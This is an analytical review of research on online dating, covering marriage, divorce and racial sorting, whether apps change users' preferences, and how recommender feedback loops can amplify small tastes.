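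Two-earner couples became less common because more wives were not in the labour force, so couples became less alike in employment. The share of wives who earned more than their husbands did not clearly change.

Desktop sites may have increased divorces by showing married people that they had alternatives. The increase came from use by people aged 35 and over, who were the most likely to be married already. Among people under 35, a 1% increase in use went with 0.23% more marriages. Ershov and colleagues suggest that in the mobile era, endless profiles encouraged people to keep looking instead of settling down. Apps for LGBTQ+ people were the exception, with slightly more marriages where people used them more.

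They attribute part of the fall in divorces to the fall in marriages, since people who don't marry can't divorce. But most divorces end marriages that began years earlier, so this explanation works only if marriages had been falling for some time.

Other studies don't find the same pattern. Hwang and colleagues found almost no change in marriage or divorce rates as platforms became more popular between 2008 and 2018. They also cite a 2026 paper by Jung and Lusher, who used Google searches for Tinder and found no effect on marriage rates but more divorces and separations. The evidence is too inconsistent to show that dating apps have made marriage less common or less stable.

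### Why the two American studies disagree on race

Hwang and colleagues found that Tinder reduced same-race marriages, while Ershov and colleagues found that mobile apps increased the share of same-race couples. The studies differ in almost every way that could affect their results.

| | Hwang and colleagues | Ershov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2008–2018 | 2002–2013 and 2017–2023 |
| Measure of online dating | Google searches by state | Visits to sites and openings of apps by county |
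| Platforms | Eleven, separately | All combined |
| Couples | Married in 2008–2018 | All married couples |
| Allows for changes in the local racial mix | Yes | No |
| Main assumption | Without the platforms, marriage patterns in different states would have moved in parallel | Dating in nearby counties affects local couples only through local dating |

Each result could be correct for its own period, since the data on mobile apps overlap with Hwang and colleagues' data only in 2017 and 2018. Tinder may have brought people of different races together in its early years, and later apps or changes to Tinder may have had the opposite effect. Combining the platforms could also hide differences between them. If Tinder makes couples more mixed and Match.com makes them less so, the combined result depends on how many people use each.

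Marriage and divorce rates can affect how alike couples appear even if nobody changes partners. Suppose 100 same-race couples and 20 mixed couples would normally marry in a county each year, so 83% of marriages are same-race. If five of the mixed couples decide to live together without marrying, the figure rises to 87%. A study of married couples would show them becoming more alike, although the same people were together as before.

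The mobile result on race has its own weaknesses, including the size of the effect. If it holds for larger changes, a 10% rise in app use would increase the same-race share of all married couples by about 0.57 percentage points, or 57 couples in every 10,000. Most of those 10,000 couples married years ago. If 400 of them married in the past year, the same-race share among those 400 would have to rise by about 14 percentage points to produce the whole increase. An effect this large is hard to believe unless it built up over several years, or many mixed couples divorced or moved away.

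The instrument is also weak, as Ershov and colleagues acknowledge. Dating in nearby counties predicts local dating poorly. For the mobile result on race, one standard measure of the instrument's strength is about 2, and economists usually look for at least 10. Weak instruments can produce large and misleading estimates. Without the instrument, app use had no clear relationship with the share of same-race couples. In the instrument's favour, the effects on marriage and divorce disappeared when the researchers replaced the nearby counties with random ones, and were similar when they used counties further away.

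Ershov and colleagues take account of a county's population, income, and shares of women and young adults, but not of changes in its racial mix. Suppose white families move out of several neighbouring counties and those counties become more mixed. Same-race couples would probably become rarer even if sorting stayed the same. If dating apps became more or less popular there over the same years, the researchers could wrongly link app use to the decline in same-race couples.

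Hwang and colleagues' study is the more convincing of the two on race because it looks at new marriages, separates the platforms and accounts for population change. It provides evidence of a small increase in interracial marriage where Tinder became popular, which is consistent with the direction of Thomas's survey results. It doesn't show that dating apps in general make couples more racially mixed, because two of the eleven platforms showed the opposite.

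### The missing test of ranking

None of these studies isolates the ranking algorithm. Hwang and colleagues compare Tinder with Match.com, which differ in users, pools and filters as well as rankings. Ershov and colleagues combine all the platforms and say they can't identify how online dating produced its effects. Thomas, Park and Lee compare ways of meeting and count all dating platforms as one way, however they order profiles.

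Thomas tested indirectly whether ranking makes couples more alike. The order of profiles matters most in large cities, where users can't look through everyone. If ranking strongly favoured similar people, couples who met through dating sites should be more alike in large cities than in small towns, compared with couples who met offline. Thomas found no such pattern.

This is some evidence against a strong effect that was the same everywhere, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Effects could also have cancelled out if some platforms favoured similar people and others favoured different ones. Only 42 couples in the sample said they had met through a phone app, so the test reveals little about the apps most people use now.

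A longer version of CoupLink's regional trial would be a much better test, since two weeks is too short to affect marriages. If a large American platform used a new ranking in a dozen states for several years and published the dates of the change, researchers could see whether couples in those states became more or less alike, using the same marriage data as Hwang and colleagues.

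## Whether platforms change what people want

Marriage statistics can't show whether people's preferences have changed. If Tinder did lead to a few more interracial marriages, the couples may always have been willing to marry someone of another race but hadn't met the right person. To detect a change in preferences, researchers have to study individuals, ideally before and after they use an app. Most available studies instead record whom people like, message or reject, and those choices can change even when preferences don't.

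Suppose a woman of 31 joins an app in January and likes mostly lawyers. By June she likes mostly teachers. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The app now shows her fewer lawyers, or less appealing ones.
- Lawyers have ignored her and teachers have replied, so she now likes people who she thinks will like her back.
- She is tired of the app and judges profiles at a glance, so a person's job no longer counts for much.
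- She is older and has begun to think about children, so she wants someone with regular hours, as she might have without the app.
- Months of seeing teachers on the app have given her a lasting taste for them.

Her preferences have changed in the last two cases, but the app caused the change only in the last. Her likes could look the same in all five cases.

### Ordinary change over 13 years

Researchers have to distinguish an app's effect on what people want from the changes that people go through anyway. Driebe, Stern and colleagues (2023) measured those changes over 13 years in *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*. The 382 single people who took part in a Berlin speed-dating study in 2006 rated how important 58 characteristics, such as "honest" and "financially secure", were in an ideal partner. In 2019 the researchers analysed new ratings from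 204 of them, whose average age was by then 46.

Driebe and colleagues grouped the characteristics into eight dimensions and tested whether people who had cared about a dimension more than other participants still did. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.42, ranging from 0.31 for warmth and trustworthiness to 0.47 for status and resources. Each person's order of priorities was more stable, with a correlation of 0.73, but some of that stability comes from priorities nearly everyone shares, such as valuing honesty above wealth. Without these shared priorities, the correlation was 0.53.

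Driebe and colleagues list earlier, shorter studies in which people's first and later answers correlated at 0.85 after three weeks, 0.65 after five months, and 0.51 or 0.35 after three years. Few people can have changed their ideals much in three weeks, so part of the drop below a perfect correlation must come from inconsistent answers. Researchers who questioned app users twice, five months apart, would therefore find a lot of apparent change even if the app had no effect.

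The average ratings barely changed in 13 years. On a scale from 1 to 5, the importance of status and resources rose from 2.74 to 2.88, while the importance of attractiveness fell from 3.64 to 3.55. Individual ratings changed more among people who had become parents since 2006 or planned to have a child. The correlation between their old and new ratings averaged 0.32, compared with 0.54 among people who had no children and wanted none. Only the first group came to care more about finding a family-oriented partner (3.85 to 4.23). The number of relationships people had been in made no clear difference to how stable their ideals were.

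Participants were poor judges of how they had changed. Driebe and colleagues asked them whether each dimension had become more or less important to them. The correlation between their answers and the actual change in their ratings averaged only 0.20. People did best on family orientation, at 0.45, and could barely tell how their wish for an intelligent partner had changed. Users' answers about whether an app has changed their "type" would therefore be weak evidence either way.

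The study provides a baseline but does not test the effect of dating apps, because it compares people by age, parenthood and past relationships, not by how much they used apps. Some participants must have tried apps by 2019. Most had degrees, and all were heterosexual. The 2019 questionnaire specified a partner for a committed relationship and the 2006 version did not, so the wording may explain some of the change.

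### Avoiding people one wants

People sometimes pass over the person they want most because they expect a rejection. In *Star-Cursed Lovers*, Bojd and Yoganarasimhan (2021) found signs of this on an American app that matched people through a game. Each game put four men and four women in a virtual room and gave them 90 seconds to rank the members of the other sex. The software used the rankings to form stable pairs, like those the Gale–Shapley procedure produces. Paired users could message each other but didn't have to.

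Every profile displayed one to three stars, based on the person's average rank in earlier games. The data cover 94,386 games and 24,653 users over ten months in 2014 and 2015. Three-star users generally received better ranks than two-star users, but they were also better-looking. To isolate the effect of the stars, Bojd and Yoganarasimhan compared each of the 3,494 people whose rating had changed with themselves at different times. A rating could change by luck, because it depended partly on whom a person had competed against.

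When the same person had three stars instead of two, their odds of getting a higher rank fell by about 5%. But after the game, the odds that their match would write to them first roughly doubled, and when they wrote first, their odds of getting a reply rose by about half.

Bojd and Yoganarasimhan explain this with a simple model. A player ranks people by

*value of a conversation × chance of having one − cost of rejection × chance of being rejected.*

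Suppose a man values a conversation with a three-star woman at 10, a conversation with a two-star woman at 8, and a rejection at −2. He thinks he has a 30% chance with the three-star woman and a 50% chance with the two-star woman. The three-star woman is then worth 3 − 1.4 = 1.6 to him and the two-star woman 4 − 1 = 3, so he ranks the two-star woman higher. If the three-star woman writes to him after a game, he no longer risks rejection, so he is keener to reply to her than he would be to reply to the two-star woman, even though his taste hasn't changed.

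Consistent with this account, players who had had few successful conversations ranked three-star users lower, while those who had had more ranked them higher. The unsuccessful players seem to have misjudged their chances, because Bojd and Yoganarasimhan found no evidence that three-star users were less responsive after a match.

The results for first messages are harder to explain, because writing first also risks rejection, yet both three-star and one-star users received more of them. Bojd and Yoganarasimhan suggest that people valued three-star users more and expected one-star users to be more responsive. The result for replies is based on only 385 people. A message from someone popular may also flatter the recipient enough to make the sender more attractive. Hitsch and colleagues found that people on a website in 2003 hardly avoided desirable users, but Bojd and Yoganarasimhan point out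 that displaying popularity may itself make users worry more about rejection.

Rejection can also make people less choosy. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 66 female students created profiles for a fake dating game. The researchers told some of the women that every man who had viewed their profile had given them a particularly low rating, and these women became significantly less selective. They may have wanted the same men as before but no longer expected to get them.

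### Replying to someone of another race

New beliefs about acceptance may also explain a brief change among users of OkCupid, an American dating site. In a 2013 study, the sociologist Kevin Lewis analysed the first messages and first replies that 126,134 users sent over two and a half months. He included only heterosexual contacts between people who identified with exactly one of five racial groups. Most people wrote to members of their own group. Asian and Indian users did so most, and white users least.

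But users were more willing to reply to someone of another race than earlier research had suggested. Those who replied then started more interracial exchanges themselves, as Kiderra reports in *Race and Romance, Online*, an article from Lewis's university. The increase was greatest in groups that otherwise kept most to themselves, and among people hearing from someone of another race for the first time. After about a week, the users who had replied were back to their old habits.

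Lewis calls his explanation "pre-emptive discrimination". People expect those of other races to reject them, so they don't message them. A message from someone of another race proves them wrong, and for a few days they are more hopeful. On this account, the message changes how they see their chances, not whom they find attractive. Fox News (2015) quotes a comment on the findings that makes the same point: "It's not that people's levels of prejudice are changing".

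Lewis did not randomize who received these messages or who replied to them, so users' moods might also explain the results. A user in an adventurous mood might both answer a stranger of another race and write to others, and the mood might pass within a week. Neither explanation involves a lasting change in preference.

Experiments outside dating show that measuring preferences only immediately after an intervention can mislead. *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2016) describes tests of eight real interventions and one sham on people's automatic racial preferences, with 6,321 participants. All nine reduced these preferences immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later. The paper also reports that the interventions did not change people's explicit racial preferences.

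### Familiar faces and compatibility scores

The most direct way a ranking could change what someone wants is through exposure alone, since people tend to rate something more highly after seeing it several times. Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, tested this with made-up dating profiles and compared the effect of repeated exposure with that of an explicit recommendation.

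Participants first took a dummy personality test, and all got the same vague report, meant to convince them that an algorithm understood them. They then looked at 40 photographs for one second each. For one group, four "target" faces appeared five times each, among 20 others that appeared once. Finally, participants saw the four targets and four new faces, and rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to message each person. A second group had not seen the targets before, but in the final round those faces carried a badge reading "+90% compatibility".

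Agudo and Matute report the results as *d*, the difference between the average ratings of the targets and the new faces, measured in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Faces seen five times before | Faces with the compatibility badge |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3 (184 people in these two groups) | *d* = 0.24, significant | *d* = 0.24, not significant (*p* = 0.083) |
| Experiment 4 (198 people in the dating groups) | *d* = 0.41, significant | *d* = 0.21, not significant (*p* = 0.097) |

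If people's ratings typically differed by two points, a *d* of 0.24 would be about half a point on the nine-point scale, and a *d* of 0.41 would be about 0.8 points. A third group in Experiment 3, which got neither treatment, showed no clear difference between the two sets of faces.

Agudo and Matute conclude that dating decisions are more open to covert influence than to open advice. The evidence that repetition influences people is fairly good, because it had an effect in both experiments with different sets of photographs. But the evidence that it works better than the badge is weak, because in Experiment 3 the two effects were the same size and the test for a difference between the three groups was not significant. The badge may well have a small effect that these experiments were too small to confirm.

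Participants in these experiments had no chance of a date, and they rated the faces within minutes of seeing them. The ratings also concern four particular people. A woman who warms to one man after seeing him five times may still want the same kind of man as before, and Agudo and Matute did not test whether she would also warm to other men who looked like him. Some apps show each profile to a user only once, so familiarity could affect users of those apps only if it extended from one face to similar ones.

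OkCupid had found that its match percentage predicted which users would talk at length and exchange contact details, but it suspected that people might like each other "because they think they're supposed to". To test this, it showed a much higher score to pairs that its software rated as a 30% match, as it disclosed in a 2014 blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!* It told the users the correct percentage after the experiment.

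Users sent more first messages when OkCupid displayed a 30% match as 90%, according to The Week's *OkCupid*. The company also told well-matched pairs that they were incompatible. Pairs were most likely to exchange at least four messages when they were a good match and the site told them so. OkCupid concluded that in the other cases "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

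The false score changed what OkCupid's users did, while Agudo and Matute's badge had no significant effect. OkCupid's users had more reason to respond to a score, because it came from a site they had chosen to use and they were writing to real people who might answer. If both people in a pair saw the false 90%, each could also expect the other to be interested. Agudo and Matute's participants had first encountered the algorithm only a few minutes earlier, and the people in the photographs could not reply.

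A false compatibility score can change whom users write to without changing what they want. Users who write to a 90% match and users who ignore a 30% match both want a compatible partner. The company gave them false information about who was compatible, and they acted on it.

### Fewer likes after more matches

Success may also make people choosier for a while. In *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) studied a major American app that has about 800,000 active users and shows each of them between three and nine profiles a day. Users who had recently had more matches were less likely to like the next profiles they saw. But this doesn't show that matches make people choosier. For example, someone who has just met a promising person elsewhere may like fewer people on the app and so get fewer matches.

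Rios and colleagues could not run a randomized experiment, because the company could not make users like each other. They instead used a change that the company made on 17 May 2019. The app keeps a list of people who have liked a user but whom the user has not yet seen, and liking anyone on this list creates a match at once. Before the change, the app showed users only the people on the list who had logged in during the past 45 days. Afterward, it also showed those who had not.

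Some users therefore saw inactive admirers whom the app would previously have hidden, and got more matches. Rios and colleagues compared 6,412 of these users with 8,398 similar users whose inactive admirers stayed hidden, for example because the admirers had moved away or disabled their profiles. The comparison covered only a few days, so users could not have noticed that their extra matches were with people who had stopped using the app.

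Each additional match lowered the chance that a user would like a profile in their next session by 3.2% to 6.3%, depending on the statistical model. Rios and colleagues suggest this may be because users with new matches have less time for further conversations, or because they expect a date soon and so see less need to keep looking.

A lasting change in taste is a less likely explanation. Rios and colleagues tried several measures of past activity, and only the number of matches since the user's last session had a meaningful effect. If success had permanently raised people's standards, older matches should have mattered too.

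Rios and colleagues also tested whether attractive profiles make others look worse by comparison. Users were less likely to like a profile when the others they saw that day were more attractive, but this effect was very small, much smaller than the effect of a recent match. The test covered only profiles shown on the same day, so it doesn't rule out a slower effect from months of looking at attractive people.

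### An algorithm that allows for recent matches

Rios and colleagues used these findings to design a new ranking for the app. Like CoupLink's software, theirs estimates the chance that each person in a pair will log in and like the other, but it also accounts for how many matches each has recently had. It treats people who have already liked a user separately, because those pairs need only one more like to match. Suppose a woman has a 40% chance of logging in today and a 50% chance of liking a certain man. If he has already liked her, showing him to her gives a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance of a match. If he hasn't seen her yet, he must also log in and like her. If he has a 50% chance of logging in and a 40% chance of liking her, showing them to each other today gives only a 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4% chance of a match today.

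The software then plans today's and tomorrow's lists for all users together, to maximise

*expected matches over the two days − penalty × expected rise in users' recent matches.*

The penalty exists because each match makes both people a little less likely to like anyone in their next session. The best plan may contain fractional weights, such as 0.7 for showing a man to a woman. The software turns these weights into lists by first meeting the company's rules, then filling the remaining places from the highest weight down, with admirers first. It uses only the first day's lists and makes a new plan the next day based on what users did.

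In simulations, when users had just had several matches, the software showed them more attractive people and held back some of the people who had liked them. It produced 42% more matches than the company's existing algorithm. About four-fifths of the gain came from choosing better pairs and one-fifth from accounting for recent matches.

The company tried the new ranking in Houston for a week in August 2020 and kept the old one in Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth.

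| City | Ranking in the test week | Matches, week before | Matches, test week | Likes, week before | Likes, test week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | New | 704 | 890 | 11,083 | 10,091 |
| Austin | Old | 901 | 836 | 11,440 | 11,243 |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | Old | 1,113 | 1,168 | 15,067 | 14,796 |

After allowing for the change in the other two cities, Rios and colleagues estimate that Houston had about 27 more matches a day, an increase of at least 27%. They found a gain of at least 27% across two field experiments, the second in Austin. The company's rules let the software choose only 38% of the profiles shown in Houston.

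The gain in Houston's matches under the new ranking does not seem to have come from using up old likes, even though most matches involved someone who had already liked the other person. Matches that began with a like from the same week rose from 267 the week before to 436, while those that began with an earlier like hardly changed, going from 415 to 403. One week is too short to show whether the gain would last.

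The Houston test also shows how easily a change in the profiles people see can be mistaken for a change in their tastes. Users liked 39.9% of the profiles they saw in the week before the test and 36.9% during it. The new ranking is a more likely reason for the drop than single people in Houston becoming harder to please. The old ranking favoured profiles that users would like, while the new one gave more weight to whether the other person would like them back. The additional matches may also have made people slightly choosier.

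### Rejection during a session

Fatigue can build up over a single session. In three studies reported in *A Rejection Mind-Set*, Pronk and Denissen asked people to accept or reject a series of potential partners. Participants began rejecting more people almost at once, and their chance of accepting someone fell by 27% on average between the first profile and the last. In one of the studies the partners were available to date, so the researchers could also count matches (Pronk and Denissen, 2020, *Replication data for A rejection mind-set*).

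As people went through the series of profiles, they became less satisfied with the pictures and less confident of success. Pronk and Denissen attribute the growing rejection to these two trends. Loss of confidence is a change in belief. The drop in satisfaction is closer to a change in taste, but it developed within a single series. If people start their next session as open-minded as they started this one, they were probably just tired or discouraged.

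Seeing more profiles can make people more interested in a match. PsyPost's *More choices on dating apps actually increase commitment, new study suggests* describes two experiments in which participants who chose from 31 profiles were more inclined to pursue a relationship with their match than those who chose from six. The second experiment involved 342 single dating app users aged 18 to 35.

Both findings could be correct, because the researchers measured different things. Pronk and Denissen recorded the response to every profile, while the other experiments measured interest in the match. The best option in a larger set is usually better. If each profile's appeal is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of six averages 0.86 and the best of 31 averages 0.97. A user can therefore reject a growing share of profiles and still be more enthusiastic about the one they choose.

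### How close the studies come to testing preferences

For a strong test of preference change, researchers would need to follow real users long enough to see whether an effect lasts, record their choices, and ask them what they want. None of these studies does all of this.

| Study | Realism | How long it followed people | Did it measure stated preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driebe and colleagues | High for ideals, but no test of an app | 13 years | Yes |
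| Bojd and Yoganarasimhan | High: users of a real app | Ten months of records | No, only rankings and messages |
| Lewis, as reported by Kiderra | High: users of a real site | Two and a half months | No, only first messages and replies |
| Rios and colleagues | High: users of a real app | About a week | No, only likes and matches |
| OkCupid | High: real users, but false scores | Until a pair had exchanged four messages | No, only messages |
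| Pronk and Denissen | Mixed: hypothetical and available partners | One series of profiles | No, only acceptances, satisfaction and perceived success |
| Agudo and Matute | Low: fictitious profiles | One sitting | No, only willingness to message particular people |

These studies provide good evidence that platforms can change users' choices by changing what users see, what they believe about others and how many matches they have. There is almost no evidence of a lasting change in what users want, partly because hardly any researchers looked for one, so such a change can't be ruled out. Small effects, like those of repeated exposure, could also build up over months of daily use, as some models of repeated influence assume, but a single-session experiment can't detect this.

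Dating companies already hold some of the missing data. The app that Rios and colleagues studied records when users change their settings for the age, height and other traits they want in a partner. Rios and colleagues used these records to decide which users to compare. The company could also use them to check whether users who saw a different mix of people were more likely to change their settings later. Saved settings are an imperfect guide to what people want, though, since members of the Japanese platform IBJ often searched within a narrower age range than the one they had saved.

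### A study that could settle the matter

A better study would begin before people used the app. A company could recruit new users in several large cities and ask them to rate the importance of a long list of traits, as Driebe and colleagues did. Each user would also choose from a short, fixed set of profiles of people who had agreed to meet anyone who picked them. The agreement would remove the fear of rejection, and the short set would limit fatigue.

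The company would then randomly assign users to one of two rankings for five months. For example, one could show mostly graduates and the other a representative mix. Unlike CoupLink's test, this one would not need to cover whole regions. It would measure each user's own preferences, and a few thousand participants spread over several large cities would hardly affect the competition between users.

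After five months, everyone would get the same ranking for a month and then repeat both tests. That month would give short-lived effects, such as the one Lewis found, time to fade. The researchers would also have to follow people who left the app, since those who had found a partner might have changed differently from those who had not.

The study would need to be fairly large. Driebe and colleagues found average changes of only about 0.2 standard deviations over 13 years, even for the dimensions that clearly changed. Suppose the ranking shifted the importance users place on a degree by 0.1 standard deviations, and their answers were as consistent over five months as in the earlier research, with a correlation of 0.65. The study would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If half of the participants stopped responding, it would have to start with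 about 3,600 in total. That is a small number for a company like the North American platform that included 100,000 new users in its experiment on letting people see who had liked them.

The results could distinguish between most of the explanations for why the woman switched from lawyers to teachers. If users who had seen mostly graduates liked more graduates on the app, but chose the same people from the fixed set as the other group did, the ranking had changed only their options. Their preferences had probably changed if, a month after the rankings became the same, they chose more graduates from the fixed set than the other group did and rated a degree as more important. Both groups would have aged by the same amount, so ageing could not explain the difference.

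Comparing two rankings would still not show any change that comes from using the app itself, regardless of how it orders profiles. To measure that change, the company could pay a third randomly chosen group to delay joining for six months and give them the same two tests at the start and end.

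## How a platform learns from the behaviour it influences

Recommendation software is usually retrained on users' recent behaviour. On a dating platform, that means likes for profiles that an earlier version of the software showed them.

Two feedback loops can follow. In a fixed-taste loop, the ranking shows a user more and more of what they slightly prefer, but the preference stays the same. In a moving-taste loop, seeing those profiles also strengthens the preference, and the software then learns from the stronger preference. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call the first an "ML model" loop, because the software's decisions change its training data, and the second an "individual" loop, because the decisions change the person.

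### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user likes 22% of the profiles she sees from her own racial group (the in-group) and 20% of those from other groups (the out-group). The app first shows her 500 of each, and she likes 110 from the in-group and 100 from the out-group. The app then sets the next mix in proportion to her likes, so 52.4% of the next profiles are in-group.

She still likes 22% and 20%, but she now has more in-group profiles to like. Each retraining therefore multiplies the odds of showing an in-group profile by 22/20, or 1.1. After *n* retrainings,

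*in-group share = 1.1*<sup>*n*</sup> */ (1 + 1.1*<sup>*n*</sup>*).*

After ten retrainings the share is about 72%, and after twenty it is 87%. She gains almost nothing, since the share of profiles she likes rises only from 21% to 21.4% over the first ten rounds. But the in-group's share of her likes rises from 52% to 74%. An observer who saw only the likes might conclude that she had come to care more about race.

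The error comes from counting likes without adjusting for how many profiles of each kind the software showed. If the software used likes per profile shown, the rates would be 22% and 20% every time, and the mix would stay at 52.4%.

Now suppose that what she sees also shifts her taste a little. For every 10 percentage points by which the in-group's share exceeds half, her like rate rises by 0.2 points per round for in-group profiles and falls by the same amount for out-group profiles.

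| Retrainings | In-group share, fixed taste | In-group share, moving taste | Like rates, moving taste (in-group / out-group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 22% / 20% |
| 5 | 62% | 64% | 22.8% / 19.2% |
| 10 | 72% | 86% | 25.5% / 16.5% |

In the first five rounds, it is hard to tell the two loops apart by looking at what the app shows her. Resetting the app to an equal mix after the tenth round would distinguish them. A user with a fixed taste would again like 22% of in-group profiles and 20% of the others, while a user whose taste had moved would like 25.5% and 16.5%. For the second user, a single retraining would raise the in-group share from 50% to 61%.

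The size of the shift here is invented. Seeing particular faces repeatedly can make them slightly more appealing, but researchers have not measured a lasting shift in preference towards a whole group.

### Nader's argument about race

The philosopher Karim Nader, in *Dating Through the Filters* (2021), argues that dating apps create this kind of feedback loop around race. He starts from the fact that collaborative filtering can pick up racial patterns in users' likes without data on anyone's race.

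Nader gives the example of a Black man on an app like Tinder. If Asian women on average rate Black men's profiles lower than other men's, the software can learn not to show him to users whose likes resemble theirs. An Asian woman who doesn't share the average preference may then never see him, and the software uses the matches she does make as evidence for more of the same recommendations.

Some Coffee Meets Bagel users complained that the app showed them only people of their own race, although they had stated no racial preference. The developers explained that the app showed such users people who strongly preferred the user's ethnicity. Its data showed that users who state no preference still tend to favour their own group. The app had asked people about ethnicity, so the case doesn't show that collaborative filtering can infer race by itself. Hwang and colleagues found no clear link between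 the app's popularity and same-race marriage.

The claim that race can enter rankings through likes is convincing, because it requires only that likes differ by race, and several studies have found that they do. But some of the figures should be interpreted with care. Nader reports that Black users are ten times as likely to contact white users as white users are to contact Black users. On a site where 80% of users were white and 10% Black, the group sizes alone would produce an eightfold difference if people chose whom to contact at random.

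Nader goes further and suggests that recommendations shape whom users find desirable, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It consists mainly of OkCupid's false compatibility scores, which changed whom people wrote to, and research outside dating on how images affect implicit bias. Nader also cites a simulation in which recommendations made users behave more alike. Because the simulation held everyone's preferences fixed, it supports the idea of a feedback loop in behaviour but can't support the claim that recommendations change what users want.

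### Early models of both loops

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) reports a simulation of communities of 100 artificial users. In each round, every user chose one item based on their own preferences and the order of a recommended list. "Algorithmic confounding" is the paper's term for the difficulty of telling, from the resulting data, which choices reflect users' preferences and which reflect the list.

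Chaney and colleagues measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped, compared with the overlap under ideal software that knew everyone's true preferences. When the software trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When it retrained every round, the overlap kept growing, but users did not benefit correspondingly more from their choices. The users who benefited least were generally those whose behaviour had become most like that of similar users.

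Two years later, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied tastes that move. In the simplest version of their model, each time a user sees an item, their interest in it becomes

*(1 + k) × current interest + b.*

With *b* at 0 and *k* at 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten viewings and keeps growing without limit, which Jiang and colleagues call degeneration. With *k* at −0.1, the interest shrinks to 0.35 after ten viewings and continues towards zero. The outcome depends on whether exposure strengthens or weakens an interest, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody usually knows which is true of real users.

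If seeing something does increase a user's interest in it, the software can only affect how fast that interest changes. In a simulation where software showed five of 100 items at a time, every method except random selection soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest. The user's interests degenerated faster when the software knew them exactly at each point than when it had to learn them by trial and error, so better prediction can make this feedback loop worse.

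One remedy that worked in the simulation was to keep adding new items, so that the user never saw any of them too often. The steady arrival of new users on dating platforms may not have the same effect, because an item in the model can also be a category, such as a racial group, and newcomers belong to the same few racial groups as existing users.

### Minorities in networks of people

Later studies simulated systems that recommend people instead of films or articles. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) began with data on 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network. They divided the users by age into a majority and a minority, then altered the data to vary the minority's size and how often its members connected with one another. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received suggestions of three people to follow, and the links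 they accepted became training data for the next round.

A minority gained more than its share of exposure when its members mostly connected with each other, and lost exposure when they mostly connected with the majority. In both groups, some of the algorithms eventually directed most suggestions to a few "super-stars". Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, likewise argues that unequal visibility comes from how a network's structure interacts with the software's goal, not just from biased data.

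These results cast doubt on the idea that a feedback loop always makes minorities less visible, but they transfer poorly to dating. The software in Fabbri and colleagues' study suggested friends of friends, and every accepted link was permanent, whereas most people on a dating app are strangers and a match may end within a day.

Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict Nader more directly in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*. They simulated 1,000 social media users for 60 days and found that ranking by popularity concentrated attention on a few posts, while collaborative filtering spread it widely. But each simulated user chose at random from the ten posts on the screen, so their likes contained no group tastes for collaborative filtering to pick up. The study also compared posts and individual creators, not racial groups. The study shows that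 collaborative filtering doesn't have to concentrate attention on a few people, which is compatible with Nader's claim that it separates people by race.

### Who writes first

Users' expectations can also create feedback, even without software that learns. In *Endogenous drivers of gender disparity in online dating*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) model how a small difference in how often men and women send the first message could grow, even if both follow the same rule.

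Each person has a preferred number of new contacts per day, sent and received, which the model sets to 1. If *m* is the rate at which the average man writes first and *w* the rate for the average woman, then in a market with equal numbers of each,

*change in m = (1 − m − w) × |s − w|*

*change in w = (1 − m − w) × |s − m|.*

The first bracket is how far a person's daily messages fall short of their preferred total. People write more until they reach that total, and then their rates stop changing. The second part is the absolute difference between the number of messages a person receives and the number they expect, *s*. People adjust faster when this difference is larger.

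Suppose men write slightly more than women, so women receive slightly more than men. If everyone receives less than they expect, men are further from their expectation, so their writing rate rises faster and the gap widens. If everyone receives more than they expect, women are further from theirs, so they catch up. When men and women write equally often and have reached their preferred total, each person receives half of that total, so near this balance the gap grows if *s* is above 1/2 and shrinks if it is below.

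The next table gives the outcomes that follow from the equations if men start at 0.11 and women at 0.09.

| Expected messages, *s* | Final rates (men / women) | Gap (0.02 at the start) | Men's share of first messages (55% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.503 / 0.497 | 0.007 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 0.6 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.05 | 52% |

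Tan and colleagues define the gap as the difference between the two rates, so part of its growth reflects a rise in everyone's activity. When *s* is 0.6, the gap grows fivefold, but men send 55% of first messages at both the start and the end. When *s* is 0.8, the gap more than doubles while men's share falls. The model can explain a rise in men's share of first messages only if people's expectations are fairly close to what a balanced platform delivers.

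The narrowing at low values of *s* also depends on an odd assumption, that people who receive more messages than they expect write more in response. Tan and colleagues also tested the opposite assumption, that these people write less. The gap then grew at every value of *s*, and when *s* was below 1/2, one group eventually stopped sending first messages.

Ranking matters here because it can limit how many people each user can reach. In a version with 5,000 users who each had about three possible contacts, nearly everyone ended up doing either all the writing or none of it, and the gap between the groups approached its maximum. Tan and colleagues suggest that personalised lists that limit people to a few candidates could have a similar effect. However, their users kept the same contacts throughout, while an app can add new profiles every day. Real platforms may also have far more men than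 women, as Yoo and colleagues' sample did.

The model doesn't explain where the first difference comes from or why it favours men. To test the model, researchers would need to track how many first messages each user sends and receives over time, which platforms can count. They would also need to ask users how many they expect to receive relative to the time they have.

### Exploration, consent and departures

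The outcome in the example of the 22% and 20% like rates depends on the assumptions that the app showed only what it had learned to show, that the people in the profiles had no say, and that the user never left.

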